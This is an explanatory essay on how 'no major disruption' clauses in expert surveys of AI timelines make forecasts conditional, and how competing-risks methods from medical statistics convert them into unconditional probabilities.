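# Disruption clauses in AI timeline questions, and how to turn conditional forecasts into unconditional ones

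## What a disruption clause does to a forecast date

Many surveys about the future of AI ask experts when machines will match human workers. Some of the questions include a disruption clause, an instruction to assume that no catastrophe or major disturbance interrupts scientific progress. A respondent who follows it ignores the chance of, say, a nuclear war and gives the date they would expect without one. This answer is a conditional forecast, a probability or date that assumes a stated condition holds. An unconditional forecast is the probability that such AI arrives by a given date, taking into account the chance of disruptions.

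*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the results of an October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues took part. Respondents assumed that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption." On that assumption, their combined answers gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. HLMI is the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers."

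The 2047 date is old for this field. AI Impacts ran another round of the survey in 2024, and Katja Grace, who leads it, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon." *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on computing trends now put their central estimates in the 2030s. But the clause affects any date in the same way, and 2047 is a convenient example.

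The 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 applies only if science carries on. Suppose there are 100 possible futures, all starting in late 2023, and that in 20 of them a catastrophe before 2047 ends AI research for good (20 is a round number for the arithmetic, not an estimate). Science carries on in the other 80, which are the futures the respondents were describing. HLMI arrives by 2047 in half of those 80, or 40 futures.

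The other 20 futures contain a catastrophe. If AI research moves at the same mix of speeds in these as in the rest, HLMI would have arrived by 2047 in ten of them had there been no catastrophe. In five of those ten, HLMI arrives before the catastrophe, while in the other five the catastrophe comes first and HLMI never arrives. Adding the first five to the 40 futures where HLMI arrives by 2047 and there is no catastrophe gives 45 out of 100, so the unconditional forecast is 45%, compared with a conditional forecast of 50%.

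Even 45% is a little high as an answer to "will HLMI exist in 2047?" It counts all the futures in which HLMI has arrived by then, but in five of those a catastrophe follows, which the machines may or may not survive. Separately from disruption, the forecast dates are for when machines could do every task, whether or not anyone has put them to work, because AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption."

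### Curves, medians and hazards

"50% by 2047" is one point on a cumulative probability curve, which gives the chance that the event has happened by each year. The year the curve crosses 50% is its median. Grace and colleagues collected three pairs, each a year and a probability, from every respondent, fitted a smooth curve to each set of three, and averaged the curves. The average curve crosses 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

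The respondents assumed that nothing would disrupt science, so their forecasts form an undisturbed arrival curve, F(t), which is the probability that AI would arrive by time t without a disruption. In the 100 futures, F is 50% at 2047. The disruption-free probability, S(t), is the chance that no disruption has happened by time t, and it is 80% at 2047.

Statisticians call the catastrophe in this example a competing event, one that prevents the event of interest if it comes first. The idea is most familiar in medicine. *No cure for cure models* (Putter and Andersen, 2026) discusses 1,406 leukemia patients who had bone marrow transplants, of whom 154 relapsed and 343 died without relapsing. A patient who has died can no longer relapse, so a doctor might want to know either of two numbers: how many patients would relapse in "a hypothetical world where the competing risk is not present", or how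 many relapse in the real world, where some die first.

The real-world figure is the cumulative incidence I(t), which for AI is the probability that AI has arrived by time t and that no stopping disruption came first. A stopping disruption is one after which nobody ever builds AI of the stated kind. In the 100 futures, I(t) is 45% at 2047. People easily confuse the two quantities, and not only in AI forecasting. In *Competing risks and the clinical community*, Koller, Raatz and colleagues (2011) reviewed 50 clinical studies from high-impact journals and found problems with competing events in 35 of them. In 24 of those 35, the researchers had used a standard survival curve that treats patients who died of something else as if the study had only lost track of them.

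How the two curves separate over time depends on the hazard of each event, which is the rate at which it happens per year, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the hazard of HLMI is a constant 3% a year and the hazard of a stopping catastrophe is a constant 1%. In the first year, about three of the 100 futures reach HLMI and a catastrophe stops about one. In the second year, the same rates apply to the 96 or so that remain, and so on.

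A constant 3% turns out to fit the survey rather well. With no disruption, it gives a 10% chance of HLMI after three and a half years and a 50% chance after 23, close to the respondents' 2027 and 2047. Out of 100 futures, the two hazards produce the following counts:

| Years from the start | HLMI, if nothing could stop it | HLMI has arrived | Catastrophe came first | Neither so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
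| 10 | 26 | 25 | 8 | 67 |
| 20 | 45 | 41 | 14 | 45 |
| 40 | 70 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 80 | 91 | 72 | 24 | 4 |
| 160 | 99 | 75 | 25 | 0 |

After ten years the clause makes a difference of about one future in 100. After 80 years it makes a difference of 19.

### Curves that level off below 100%

The number of futures that reach HLMI levels off at 75 out of 100, because for every three that reach it, one has a catastrophe instead. Koller and colleagues' formula for constant hazards gives the same ceiling. It divides the hazard of the event by the sum of that hazard and the hazard of the competing event, which here is 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%.

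The median moves modestly, from about 23 years after the start on the undisturbed curve to about 27 on the unconditional one. The undisturbed curve reaches 90% after about 77 years, but the unconditional curve never does, because HLMI arrives in only 75 of the 100 futures, however long one waits. *Estimating restricted mean survival time and expected life-years lost* (Mozumder, Rutherford and Lambert, 2021) uses the standard term "improper distribution function" for a curve like this, whose total always stays below 1.

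The median can also disappear if the ceiling is 50% or lower. With constant hazards, this means that catastrophe is at least as likely as AI in any given year. If AI has a hazard of 3%, the yearly chance of a catastrophe that ends AI research for good would have to be at least 3%, which implies slightly better than even odds of one by 2047. That is a very grim view, but a slower technology requires a much lower catastrophe risk. A milestone with a hazard of 0.75% a year has an undisturbed median about 92 years away. With the same 1% catastrophe hazard as before, its ceiling is 43%. A forecaster could then give a median of 92 years under a disruption clause and, without one, say that the milestone will probably never be reached.

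Putter and Andersen point out that the final level of the competing event's curve is the probability that the event of interest never happens, which is 25% in the table. Before the end, the futures without HLMI include some that may still reach it and some that cannot. At year 40 there are 40 such futures, 20 of each kind.

Even without disruption, a forecast curve can stay low because people doubt that the technology will work. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 170 people in 2012 and 2013 about a weaker version of HLMI, a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Their question had a disruption clause, and respondents could tick "never" instead of naming a year. Twenty-eight people (16.5%) ticked it when asked when the probability would reach 90%, and seven did for 50%. If the 28 followed the clause,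 they were not 90% sure that the technology would ever work, even without disruptions such as wars. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages, so their published median of 2075 for the 90% date covers only the people who named a year.

The AI Impacts analysis hides such doubts in a different way, because the type of curve that Grace and colleagues fitted to each person's answers has to rise to 100% eventually. A former AI Impacts employee notes in *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* that this assumes everyone thinks HLMI is certain to come in the end, "which is probably not a safe assumption." The fitted curve gives a 90% date even for someone who puts the chance of HLMI ever arriving below 90%, so that date deserves less trust than the median.

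For comparison, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a forecast with no disruption clause. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as affordable AI that outperforms strong human professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. There is no 90% date this century, because the chance by 2100 is only 80%. The other 20% covers every way the panel might not reach that agreement by then, including war, technical failure and disagreement over whether AGI exists.

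### Why use a clause at all

The best argument for a disruption clause is that it limits the question to what respondents know about. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents may lack "expertise in non-technical factors that influence the trajectory of AI." A specialist in neural networks has some basis for judging how fast the methods are improving, but probably can't judge the odds of a war between great powers any better than anyone else. With a clause, the specialist can forecast AI progress assuming no such war, and someone who studies wars can estimate the odds of one.

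A disruption clause also separates disagreement about AI from disagreement about catastrophe. Suppose two researchers both put the hazard of HLMI at 3% a year, but one also expects a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe and the other expects none. Without the clause, their forecasts for 80 years out would be 72% and 91%, and a reader would think they disagreed about AI. With the clause, both would say 91%. The clause also helps explain changes over time. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the AI Impacts median for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. Since both surveys included the clause, the shift is more likely to reflect changed opinions about AI than changed fears about world events, provided that respondents noticed the clause.

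A conditional forecast is also reusable. People who disagree about how likely catastrophe is can start from the same undisturbed curve and each apply their own probability. An unconditional answer already includes the respondent's unstated guess about disruption, which nobody can remove without asking what it was.

A forecast with a disruption clause gives the chance that the technology arrives by a certain date if no disruption occurs. Planners, such as a ministry deciding when to expect large job losses, need a probability that also accounts for possible wars and other disruptions. If read as an unconditional prediction, the conditional forecast gives too high a probability for any given date and too early a median. The size of the correction depends mostly on how far away the date is. At the hazards in the table, it is very small for a forecast ten years out and large for one late in the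 century.

Conditional forecasts can be useful. Sarma and colleagues recommend more of them for decision-makers, but the conditions they have in mind are policies, such as different investment or diplomatic choices. Officials can choose a level of investment, but they can't choose a world without major disruption, so a forecast for that world is only one input to their decisions.

That undisturbed world is also less well defined than it sounds. Koller and colleagues point out that survival in a "virtual world" without lung cancer deaths depends on how those deaths are prevented. A drug that cured lung cancer would not affect other causes of death, whereas a campaign that got people to stop smoking would also reduce heart disease. Similarly, rival powers might avoid a war through luck, or through treaties that also restrict AI research, and the undisturbed arrival curve would differ between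 the two cases. A respondent has to assume one of them, and probably does so without noticing.

The most common practical problem may be that the condition is easy to drop when quoting the date. Grace and colleagues keep it in their abstract, where the sentence with the 2047 date begins "If science continues undisrupted." Sarma and colleagues' report summary gives 2047 as the survey's median for HLMI, beside estimates from prediction markets and computing trends, but does not mention the condition. Someone who read only that summary would take 2047 for an unconditional forecast.

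## The wordings surveys and forecasting platforms have used

To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, a reader has to know which events respondents were told to ignore. The wordings differ more than a reader would guess from the quoted dates. In one early poll, respondents had to ignore only a catastrophe that stops progress. In the best-known surveys, they had to ignore any major setback to science, but only for some of the questions. Several published reports leave out the wording.

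### A catastrophe that halts progress

*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) contains an early disruption clause. Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 paper forms, a response rate of about 41%, at a conference on machine intelligence that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held in January 2011. They defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can stand in for people in "virtually all cognitive tasks," and asked for the years in which the chance of its existing would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress."

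Read literally, this clause excludes only global catastrophes that halt progress. Forecasts still have to account for a possible regional war, recession or ban on AI research, or a pandemic that slows research for ten years without stopping it. At least one respondent had such obstacles in mind. When Sandberg and Bostrom also asked for a milestone that would put human-level machine intelligence within five years, one person named a whole monkey brain copied in software, "without legal regulation in place." The clause gave that person no guidance on whether to count regulation when choosing a date.

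The median answers were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%. The 90% dates varied widely, with a quarter at 2250 or later and one at the year 10,000. Sandberg and Bostrom recommend taking the results with "a large grain of salt", because the group was small and had chosen to attend a conference on the subject.

The form also invited people to write "never" if they didn't expect the milestone to be reached. Two of the 35 answers implied that human-level machine intelligence is impossible, and three more put its eventual probability between 50% and 90%. So five people, or one in seven, gave no date for a 90% probability, even though they were asked to assume no catastrophe. A disruption clause removes one reason for answering "never", but people can still give that answer because they doubt the technology.

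Sandberg and Bostrom dealt with those doubts separately in a different question, about which kind of organization would get there first, by telling respondents to "assume here that such a development is possible." Later surveys by Müller and Bostrom and by AI Impacts went further. In their questions about the consequences of HLMI, they told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point. This assumption rules out technical failure as well as every catastrophe that would prevent HLMI, so the answers rest on a stronger condition than the date forecasts do.

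### A major negative disruption to science

In their 2012–13 survey, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" and then to give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. Most later surveys in this line share the quoted wording.

This exclusion is broader than the 2011 one. The disruption no longer has to be global or a catastrophe, and it doesn't have to stop anything. A war or depression that cut deeply into research for a decade would probably count, although respondents had to judge for themselves how bad a "major" disruption was. Because the clause excludes only "negative" disruptions, they should still have factored in anything that might speed science up.

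Müller and Bostrom received 170 replies from 549 people in four groups. The median dates for everyone together were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The 50% date varied somewhat by group:

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
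| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |

The overall 50% date is ten years earlier than in the 2011 poll. A broader clause should make dates earlier, since respondents can ignore more kinds of delay. But Müller and Bostrom also set an easier target, a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical person, and they asked a different and larger group of people. We can't separate these effects using the two surveys alone.

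Leaving the "never" answers out of the averages, as Müller and Bostrom did, matters mostly for the 90% date. If all 170 people answered and the 28 who ticked "never" are counted as later than any year, the median of the whole group falls at about the 60th percentile of the 142 people who named a year. The 90% date would therefore be later than the published 2075. The 50% date would hardly move, because only seven people ticked "never" for it.

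How many people seem to think HLMI is impossible also depends on how a survey lets them say so. When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI, 17.8% of respondents, about 30 people, chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim." Only two people ticked "never" for the 10% date. Some of the 30 may have skipped the date questions, or may have meant that no single method would be enough. Otherwise, they gave a year for HLMI despite considering it unreachable.

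Müller and Bostrom also published some results from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where the organizers asked a multiple-choice question without a disruption clause. Participants picked the earliest time at which machines would be able to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence." Of 123 people, 50 chose "never" and another 50 chose more than 50 years. Without a clause, "never" could mean that such machines are impossible or that civilization won't last long enough to build them. Probably few people at an AI conference had the end of civilization in mind, but the results don't separate the two meanings.

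### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts reused Müller and Bostrom's clause but made the target harder. Its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes the HLMI question as "much like Müller and Bostrom's", with a refined definition. AI Impacts tightened the definition partly because it feared that people had read the older one as a fairly low bar.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the full text of the question, which starts with the definition. Next come instructions to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility instead of adoption. The disruption clause comes last, in the same words that Müller and Bostrom used.

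The main publication on the 2016 round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), reported a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at all tasks within 45 years. Neither the paper nor its supplement includes the clause, so someone who read only the paper would take this for an unconditional forecast. The evidence that respondents saw a clause is indirect but strong. AI Impacts based the question on one that had it, and its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes almost all of the 2022 questions as identical to those of 2016. Grace and colleagues also cite the clause as a possible explanation for a pattern that appeared in all three rounds.

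The three rounds produced these dates for HLMI:

| Round | People who took the survey | Answers to the HLMI question | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 259 | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 461 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 |

The first two rounds went to authors at the machine learning conferences NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML. In 2023 AI Impacts added four venues. Grace and colleagues checked whether the wider sample explained the shift to earlier dates and found that the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences held very similar opinions to the full sample.

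AI Impacts asked for the dates in two formats, and each respondent saw only one of them. In the fixed-probabilities format, people gave the number of years until the chance of HLMI reached 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they gave the chance that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. (The last figure should have been 50 years. AI Impacts made a typing error in 2016 and kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.)

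The two formats are logically equivalent, but people answer them differently. In 2016, the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities format put a 50% chance of HLMI 40 years away, while in the fixed-years format the median chance of HLMI within 40 years was 30%. In 2023, the fixed-probabilities answers gave a 50% chance after 17 years and the fixed-years answers after 34. AI Impacts averages the two because nobody knows which is more accurate. This 17-year gap is much larger than the shift of about four years that a 1% yearly risk of a stopping catastrophe produced in the earlier example, so correcting for the clause changes what the date means without making it precise.

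The formats also differ in how they record the views of people who doubt that HLMI will ever come. AI Impacts gave no "never" box, but some people in the fixed-probabilities format typed "never" or "infinity" instead of a number. Grace and colleagues entered these answers as 100 million years, which keeps them in the average. Respondents in the fixed-years format could express "never" only by giving low probabilities. Someone who puts a 30% chance on HLMI in 40 years may expect it in 60 years or may doubt that it will ever come, and the three probabilities they give don't show which.

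Only the survey's HLMI questions include the clause. The questions about full automation of labor (FAOL), which produce much later dates, don't include it, and neither do the questions about 39 narrower tasks. AI Impacts counted one of these narrower tasks as feasible when a lab with top-level resources could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. That definition assumes that well-funded labs still exist, but AI Impacts didn't tell respondents to assume this. A careful respondent would give a somewhat lower probability for distant dates to allow for futures without such labs.

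The 2023 dates are now mostly of historical interest, and their age is a bigger problem for anyone using them today than the disruption clause. Correcting for disruption would move the HLMI date later than 2047, while the newer estimates that Sarma and colleagues report from prediction markets and computing trends are in the 2030s.

AI Impacts does not appear to have published the results of the 2024 round of the same survey series by early December 2026. Sarma and colleagues still relied on the 2023 figures in their April 2026 review of the field.

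### Dates published without their questions

Other surveys have produced dates often quoted alongside these, but their published reports don't always include what respondents were told to assume. Grace and colleagues compared their 2016 result with a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, whose HLMI question they called "almost identical" to theirs. On a fixed-probabilities basis, their median for a 50% chance was 2057, while Walsh's was 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists. The comparison is reassuring about the choice of experts, but "almost identical" questions could still differ in whether they include a disruption clause, since the clause is only one sentence long.

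Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They avoided terms like HLMI and asked when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that humans are currently paid to do. The median answer gave AI a 50% chance of reaching the 99% level within 50 years. They say each page of questions came with specific instructions, but the paper does not reproduce them, so it is unclear whether its dates are conditional on undisturbed progress.

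They let respondents enter any number of years, and treated answers above 5,000 years as "never." Fifteen people gave at least one such answer. The number depended on how much the AI had to be able to do:

| Share of paid human tasks | Kind of AI | People who in effect answered "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Many specialized systems | 5 |
| 90% | Many specialized systems | 6 |
| 90% | One broadly capable system | 8 |
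| 99% | Either kind | 15 |

This pattern suggests that most of the 15 doubted the technology rather than expected a catastrophe. A catastrophe that ended AI research early would prevent all five milestones, so anyone who expected one should have answered "never" to all of them, and at most five people did. Some respondents also wrote in the comments that they meant the milestone was impossible or would never happen. Like Müller and Bostrom, Gruetzemacher and colleagues left these "never" answers out of their numerical results, so the published dates are earlier than they would be if the full group were counted.

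*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a late 2019 survey of machine learning researchers that used another target, machines that can do "every or almost every task" that humans can do now. AI Impacts warns that this survey reworded many of the 2016 questions, including the definition of HLMI, so much of its data is not directly comparable.

Surveys with different wordings are often compared anyway. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which discusses the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, lists 50% dates for HLMI of 2060 from Zhang and colleagues, 2061 from the 2016 AI Impacts survey and 2068 from Gruetzemacher and colleagues. These dates span only eight years, but the three surveys had different targets. The 2061 date also assumes that science continues undisturbed, and it is unclear from the Gruetzemacher paper whether the 2068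 date does too. Since such a clause can move a median by several years, the close agreement may be partly a coincidence.

### Disruption as part of the outcome

A forecasting platform can also make disruption part of the event that people forecast. In a 2024 question on Metaculus, a website that combines probabilities given by members of the public, people forecast whether the world will get to 2050 with neither AGI nor a major global conflict. Ninety-nine forecasters together gave this a 5% chance.

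This forecast is about the real world and doesn't require any assumptions. The 5% is the chance that neither AGI nor a major global conflict has happened by 2050, much like the "neither so far" column in the earlier table of 100 futures. The other 95% covers futures with AGI, a conflict, or both.

A reader can infer little about AI from the 5% alone. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of reaching 2050 without a major global conflict. Dividing 5% by 50% gives a 10% chance that AGI has not arrived by 2050 if there is no such conflict, and so a 90% chance that it has. If the forecaster gives only a 10% chance of avoiding conflict, dividing 5% by 10% lowers that chance to 50%. The combined question is therefore useful for AI timelines only alongside a separate forecast for conflict. Even then, a major global conflict is not the same as a disruption to science, since AI research could continue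 through a global war.

A question's title may also signal a condition without stating it. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) refers readers to a Metaculus question called "Conditional date of Artificial General Intelligence" but does not give the condition. The word "conditional" is not enough to identify a disruption clause, because a date can instead be conditional on AGI arriving before some deadline, as the median year from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel is. That kind of condition excludes every future in which AGI misses the deadline, including those without any disruption where the technology is harder than people expected.

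### The wordings side by side

The table covers date questions unless it says otherwise.

| Source | Year asked | Clause | What it excludes | Was "never" allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth conference poll, published by Müller and Bostrom | 2006 | None | Nothing | Yes, as one of the choices |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2011 | "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress" | Global catastrophes that stop progress | Yes, in writing |
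| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" | Any major setback to science | Yes, as a box to tick |
| AI Impacts, HLMI questions | 2016, 2022, 2023 | Same as Müller and Bostrom | Any major setback to science | No box, but in 2023 some people typed it |
| AI Impacts, FAOL and task questions | 2016, 2022, 2023 | None | Nothing | No box, but in 2023 some people typed it |
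| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | The paper does not print the instructions | Unclear from the paper | Yes, in effect, through answers above 5,000 years |
| Metaculus, AGI or conflict by 2050 | 2024 | None; "without a major global conflict" is part of the outcome | Nothing | Does not apply to a yes-or-no question |

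## What respondents are being asked to assume

Respondents can interpret the usual disruption clause, "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption," in different ways. One might imagine a world where nothing can disrupt science, while another imagines one where disruptions are possible but none occurs, so two people with the same beliefs about AI and war can give different dates. Respondents also have to decide for themselves which events count as major negative disruptions.

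### Three ways to assume no disruption

Let T be the time when AI would arrive if nothing disrupted science, and let D be the time of the first disruption. The table shows three things a respondent could mean by "the probability of AI by time t". The last column assumes annual hazards of 5% for AI and 0.5% for disruption.

| Reading | What the respondent supposes | Probability | Answer for 20 years |
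|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption removed | Nothing can disrupt science | P(T ≤ t) | 63.2% |
| No disruption by the date | Science happens to reach time t undisturbed | P(T ≤ t given D > t) | 63.2% |
| AI comes first | No disruption happens before AI arrives | P(T ≤ t given T < D) | 66.7% |

With disruption removed, the answer is the undisturbed arrival curve, F(t). Out of 1,000 futures, AI arrives within 20 years in 632.

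A respondent who supposes no disruption by the date sets aside the about 95 futures in which one happens within 20 years. AI arrives in time in 572 of the other 905, which is 63.2% again. The two readings agree because T and D are independent in this example, so the timing of a disruption is unrelated to how fast AI research would have gone without one. The chance that AI arrives by time t and no disruption happens by then is therefore F(t) × S(t). Dividing this by S(t), the probability of the condition, gives F(t).

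The "AI comes first" reading gives a different probability, 66.7%. AI eventually arrives before any disruption in 909 of the 1,000 futures, and it arrives within 20 years in 606 of those 909.

This is higher because a disruption is more likely to come before a late arrival than an early one. Among the 632 futures where AI would arrive within 20 years, a disruption comes first in 26, or 4%. Among the 368 where AI would take longer, it comes first in 65, or 18%. Leaving out these 91 futures therefore makes AI research look faster than it is.

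Suppose AI has a constant hazard a and disruption has a constant hazard d. Under the "AI comes first" assumption, the probability that AI arrives within t years is 1 − e^(−(a + d)t). This is the same as if AI had a hazard of a + d and disruption were impossible, so a higher risk of disruption makes the forecast date earlier. With a at 5% a year, raising d from 0.5% to 5% would increase the 20-year conditional probability from 66.7% to 86.5%, while the unconditional probability that AI arrives within 20 years, ahead of any disruption, would fall from 61% to 43%.

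Demographers see the same effect in human deaths. *Makeham Mortality Models as Mixtures* (Patricio and Missov, 2023) derives the general formula for a population in which people die either of ageing or from a constant background risk of premature death. Among people who die of ageing, very long lives are rarer than they would be without the background risk, because those who age slowest have the most time to die of something else.

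The difference can be several years. With the hazards used earlier, 3% for HLMI and 1% for catastrophe, the median is 23 years away if disruption is removed and 17 years away if HLMI comes before catastrophe.

The clause has no end date, so its wording allows all three readings. If the question asks for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, respondents can take those 20 years as the undisturbed period. AI Impacts' fixed-probabilities format gives no date, so it is natural to assume no disruption until HLMI arrives. This reading could make dates in that format somewhat earlier, but it is unlikely to explain why the 2023 median was only half as far away as in the fixed-years format. If the hazards are constant, the hazard of disruption would have to be as high as that of HLMI arriving to halve the median.

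Müller and Bostrom probably didn't intend the "AI comes first" reading, since they let respondents tick "never," an answer that contradicts the assumption that AI comes first. The review *Competing-Risk Cure Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in medical models that group patients by what will eventually happen to them. Such models condition on a future event type "presumed to be determined at baseline," as if each patient's eventual event were already settled on the first day.

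Andersen and Keiding, in *Interpretability and importance of functionals in competing risks and multistate models*, offer three principles for checking whether a statistic of this kind means anything in practice. A 2010 blog post about the paper, under almost the same title, lists them as "do not condition on the future", "do not regard individuals at risk after they have died" and "stick to this world." The "AI comes first" reading conditions on the future, and so does supposing no disruption by 2047, at least for someone forecasting today. Removing disruption fails to stick to this world. Every reading of a disruption clause therefore breaks a rule, which is a fair objection to treating the resulting date as a final answer. The blogger adds that breaking a rule may be harmless in an intermediate step if the result is easy to convert into something sensible, and a conditional forecast ought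 to work that way.

### Learning that nothing happened, and preventing it

Removing disruption and supposing that none happens give the same answer only when T and D are independent. They can give different answers when something affects both. Suppose that rivalry between great powers speeds up AI research and also makes war more likely, and that half of 100 futures are tense and half are calm:

| | Tense futures | Calm futures | All |
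|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| AI would arrive within 20 years if there were no war | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| No war happens within 20 years | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| No war happens and AI arrives | 20 | 18 | 38 |

If somebody could prevent every war and leave the rest of the world as it was, AI would arrive within 20 years in 60 of the 100 futures, or 60%. A respondent who instead supposes that no war happens counts only the 70 peaceful futures, and AI arrives in time in 38 of those, or 54%. This figure is lower because most of the peaceful futures are calm ones, where AI research is slower. Preventing a war wouldn't make a calm future more likely, because the rivalry would still be there.

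Medical statisticians have long dealt with this distinction. Wong, Lambert and colleagues (2019) explain the two standard measures in *Conditional crude probabilities of death for English cancer patients*. The net probability of death is the probability that the patient would die if only cancer could kill them, and it corresponds to F(t). The crude probability leaves the other causes of death in place and is the same as the cumulative incidence.

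Wong and colleagues found that the two measures were very similar for young patients but differed more for older ones. Among people diagnosed with lung cancer between the ages of 15 and 44, 73.2% died of it within ten years and only 0.5% died of anything else, so removing the other causes would change very little. Among people diagnosed with melanoma at 75 or older, 21.8% died of it and 51.0% died of something else, so removing the other causes would change a lot.

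*A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) defines the net probability as the risk if "we had somehow eliminated competing events" (here, deaths from other causes). That can differ from the risk among patients who happened not to die of anything else, since those patients may have been healthier to begin with.

People often confuse the two in drug trials as well. *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues, 2026) discusses the effect of a treatment when patients follow the trial's instructions, meaning the effect if everybody had followed them. Many researchers take it to be the effect among those who did follow them, which Hernán and colleagues call a misconception. Comparing only the patients who kept taking their pills could be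 misleading, since they may differ from those who stopped.

The clearest advice comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes guidelines for drug trials that regulators in the US, Europe, China and elsewhere have adopted. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1), covers events that complicate a trial's results, such as a patient taking extra medication. One option it describes is a "hypothetical" strategy, in which researchers estimate what the result would have been if the event had not occurred.

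ICH warns that a phrase such as "if the patient does not take additional medication" is ambiguous. It could describe a patient who can't get medication they need, and who may be very ill, or one who doesn't need it and is probably doing well. Similarly, science might continue undisturbed because somebody prevents an imminent war, or because the world is peaceful enough that no war was likely. ICH tells researchers to make clear which scenario they mean. The AI surveys' one-sentence clauses don't specify this.

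Asking respondents to imagine prevention would help, but the answer would still depend on the method of prevention, as in Koller and colleagues' lung cancer example. *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events* (2019) points out that scientists don't agree on what intervention, if any, would eliminate competing causes of death. Hernán and colleagues go further and object to hypothetical scenarios that could never happen, partly because such scenarios don't help people make decisions. A world in which no major war, pandemic or depression is possible is presumably one of them.

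Disruption clauses are still useful for comparing surveys from different years. *Monitoring Temporal Trends in Cancer Survival* similarly defends net survival for comparing cancer survival over time, though it concedes that the measure has a "somewhat awkward interpretation". The awkwardness of disruption clauses matters less if all respondents imagine roughly the same world.

A forecast with disruption removed is harder to check afterwards. Monterrubio-Gómez, Constantine-Cooke and Vallejos (2022), in *A review on competing risks methods for survival analysis*, note that data on which event came first, and when, can't reveal how long each event would have taken alone unless researchers add assumptions they can't test, usually independence. This is a problem even with thousands of patients, and AI has only one history. If a disruption ended AI research in 2035, nobody would find out when AI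 would otherwise have arrived. A forecast for 2047 with disruption removed would then have no known right answer, while one that supposed no disruption by 2047 would be void, like a bet on a cancelled match.

### Which events count

Even if all respondents assumed no disruption in the same way, they could still disagree about what counts as one. ICH recommends defining an event by its reason, size or timing where these matter. A trial might define "stopping treatment" as stopping because of side effects or because the drug isn't working, and "extra medication" as only medication above a stated dose. The usual disruption clause is much less detailed, and each part of it can be read in more than one way.

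"Major" could mean stopping most research for a decade, or only delaying AI by two years.

"Negative" could mean bad for research or bad for people. The difference matters for deliberate slowdowns of AI. When Grace and colleagues asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose somewhat or much slower than the current speed. These respondents might not see a slowdown as negative.

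"Human scientific activity" could mean science in general or AI research in particular, and whether it includes the things AI research needs, such as chips and money, is unclear. The word "human" may also be a problem if AI systems take over much of the research, because people would then be doing less science even though nothing had disrupted progress.

The table applies the usual clause, and the narrower one that Sandberg and Bostrom used in 2011, to six possible events. "Ignore" means that respondents should forecast as if the event won't happen, and "count" means that they should allow for it.

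| Event | "without major negative disruption" | "no global catastrophe halts progress" |
|---|---|---|
| A large nuclear war | Ignore | Ignore, if it would halt progress |
| A pandemic like COVID-19 | Unclear | Count |
| A chip shortage after a war over Taiwan | Unclear | Count |
| A collapse in AI funding | Unclear | Count |
| A treaty banning advanced AI | Unclear | Count |
| A deliberate slowdown by the laboratories | Probably count | Count |

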